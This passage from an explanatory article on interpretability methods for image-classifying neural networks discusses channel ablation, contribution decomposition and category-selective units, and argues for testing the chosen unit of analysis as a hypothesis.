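Ablation can also overstate a channel's role, because later layers may receive a combination of activations that no photograph would produce. Suppose a later channel detects bare rock by subtracting a snow channel's activation from a mountain channel's. On a snowy mountain, both activations are 1, so the rock channel gives 0. If a researcher removes the snow channel, the rock channel rises to 1. The fall in ski-resort accuracy then reflects both the lost evidence for snow and the false evidence for rock.

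Hu and colleagues describe a similar problem in neuroscience. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, but permanent damage to the same region causes only a temporary deficit. The silencing apparently disturbs other circuits that the song depends on, so the immediate effect makes the region seem more important to singing than it is.

In the CIFAR-10 networks that Morcos and colleagues studied, replacing a channel's activations with their average did significantly more damage than setting them to zero. This may be because zero is a common output after a ReLU. For example, the curve channel that Olah's group studied most closely is zero most of the time and rarely takes its average value.

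### Contribution instead of activation

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, estimate what a channel adds to the network's output instead of how active it is. The simplest estimate multiplies the activation h by the gradient of the output y:

contribution = h · ∂y/∂h

In the following invented example, y is the car score.

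| Channel | Activation | Gradient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheels | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Beaks | 2 | −1.5 | −3 |

The grass channel is the most active but contributes nothing, and the beak channel counts against the answer. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so they can't show whether a channel counts for or against the answer.

The simple product fails for the two wheel channels with a capped score. When their sum is above the cap, a small change in either doesn't affect the score, so both gradients are zero. Melander and colleagues mainly use Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual values. If both channels start at zero and rise together, they affect the score only in the first half of the path, so each gets a contribution of 0.5. Removing one channel at a time would miss this shared contribution.

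Researchers calculated how much each channel in a ResNet-50 contributed to the top class score for 50,000 photographs. At every layer examined, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were. In early layers, a channel that contributed strongly for the top class at some positions usually contributed strongly against it at others. This link weakened in later layers.

They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the contributions to find groups of channels that act together. For the class "black widow", they removed 2% of the channels, chosen from the two groups most closely associated with the class. This greatly reduced accuracy on that class but had little effect on other classes. Keeping only the selected channels gave a network that could recognize black widows and little else. Across ImageNet's classes, choosing channels by contribution worked more reliably than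 choosing them by activation and required fewer removals.

A channel's contribution doesn't explain what the channel detects, so Melander and colleagues also mapped which pixels acted through each group. They found that one group associated with violins responded to features such as shiny wood and hands in photographs from several classes.

### Choosing channels before measuring the damage

Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, reversed the order of the ski-resort experiment, which started with the damage and then looked at the units' labels. They trained an AlexNet on ImageNet photographs without labels, teaching it to represent altered copies of the same photograph alike. They then showed it images from brain-scanning experiments and picked out the units that responded most to faces, bodies,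 scenes or written words.

Switching off all the face units lowered accuracy by 53.2 points on the ten ImageNet classes it harmed most, while switching off the scene units raised accuracy on those classes by 2.4 points. The researchers chose the ten classes with one set of images and measured the losses with another, so the large drop didn't come from picking classes that scored badly by chance. Removing random sets of the same number of units produced no such differences between classes.

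The classes that depended on the face units included several dog breeds, along with "seat belt" and "cradle", whose photographs often contain people. ImageNet has no face class, so some mismatch was unavoidable, but "face" is probably too narrow a label for these units. Activation strength before the units' removal predicted the damage better, with accuracy falling more on classes that had activated them more strongly (the correlation was −0.57 on average). The network had learned without class labels, so its specialized units can't be a by-product of learning to classify photographs.

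In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (July 2026), Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues ran a similar test on a small CIFAR-10 network with 224 channels. They built a searchable record of each channel's statistics, including the class it is most selective for. For each class, they retrieved eight matching channels and set them to zero.

| Channels removed | Accuracy on the target class |
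|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Eight at random | 96.4% |
| Eight retrieved for the class | 61.7% |

The starting accuracy is 100% because the test used only photographs that the network had classified correctly. Accuracy could therefore only fall, whether the channels removed were retrieved or random. The gap between retrieved and random channels grew from 11.2 points with three channels to 34.7 with eight, so recognizing a class depends on several channels. The gap was large for nine of the ten classes but only 4.7 points for deer, the class with the fewest selective channels.

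This result concerns groups of channels and the class they prefer, whereas Morcos and colleagues removed single channels and measured the error over all classes, so it need not contradict their finding that selective channels are unimportant. A random control doesn't rule out the possibility that channels selective for any class are more important in general. Removing eight truck channels would show how much of the damage to cat classification depends on choosing cat channels.

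Chouman and colleagues also multiplied the activations of eight retrieved channels by 30, 50 or 70. This changed the network's answer to the intended class in 76.3% of trials, compared with 6.7% for random channels. These multiples push activations well outside their normal range, so the experiment is better evidence that the channels can control the answer than of how they normally do so.

### The unit as a hypothesis

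Prince and colleagues also used their specialized units to predict activity in the matching regions of the human brain. Dipani and Murty examined a wide range of networks in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* (2026) and found that such units were neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting brain activity. They removed the specialized units and fitted a new model to the remaining ones, so it could use relevant information from any of them. Their result shows that this information is widely distributed, but not that the network can recognize objects without the specialized units, which is what Prince and colleagues tested.

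Hu and colleagues regard this kind of confusion as a general problem. Information can be present in a unit without the network using it, as in the groups where Hayne and colleagues' probes succeeded but removal had little effect. Hu and colleagues also separate the claim that a unit matters from the claim that it does a particular job. A large loss after ablation supports the first claim, but several jobs could explain the same loss.

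Some researchers propose treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis. This means first saying exactly which behaviour needs explaining, then testing whether the chosen unit explains it better than a smaller or larger one. If a single channel seems important, researchers should check whether the rest of the layer can do the same job without it. They should also check whether a few channels are enough when a pattern across the whole layer seems important. Learned directions need the same tests, because an autoencoder can find an interpretable direction that the network doesn't use.

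If the channel is the right unit of analysis, removing the snow channel should reduce accuracy on ski resorts more than removing a comparable mixture of channels. If the channel detects snow, removing it should also reduce accuracy on other snowy scenes, but not on scenes without snow, and should make the network confuse ski resorts with bare mountains. If accuracy on beaches fell just as much, the channel would still be important, but "snow" would be the wrong description of what it does.
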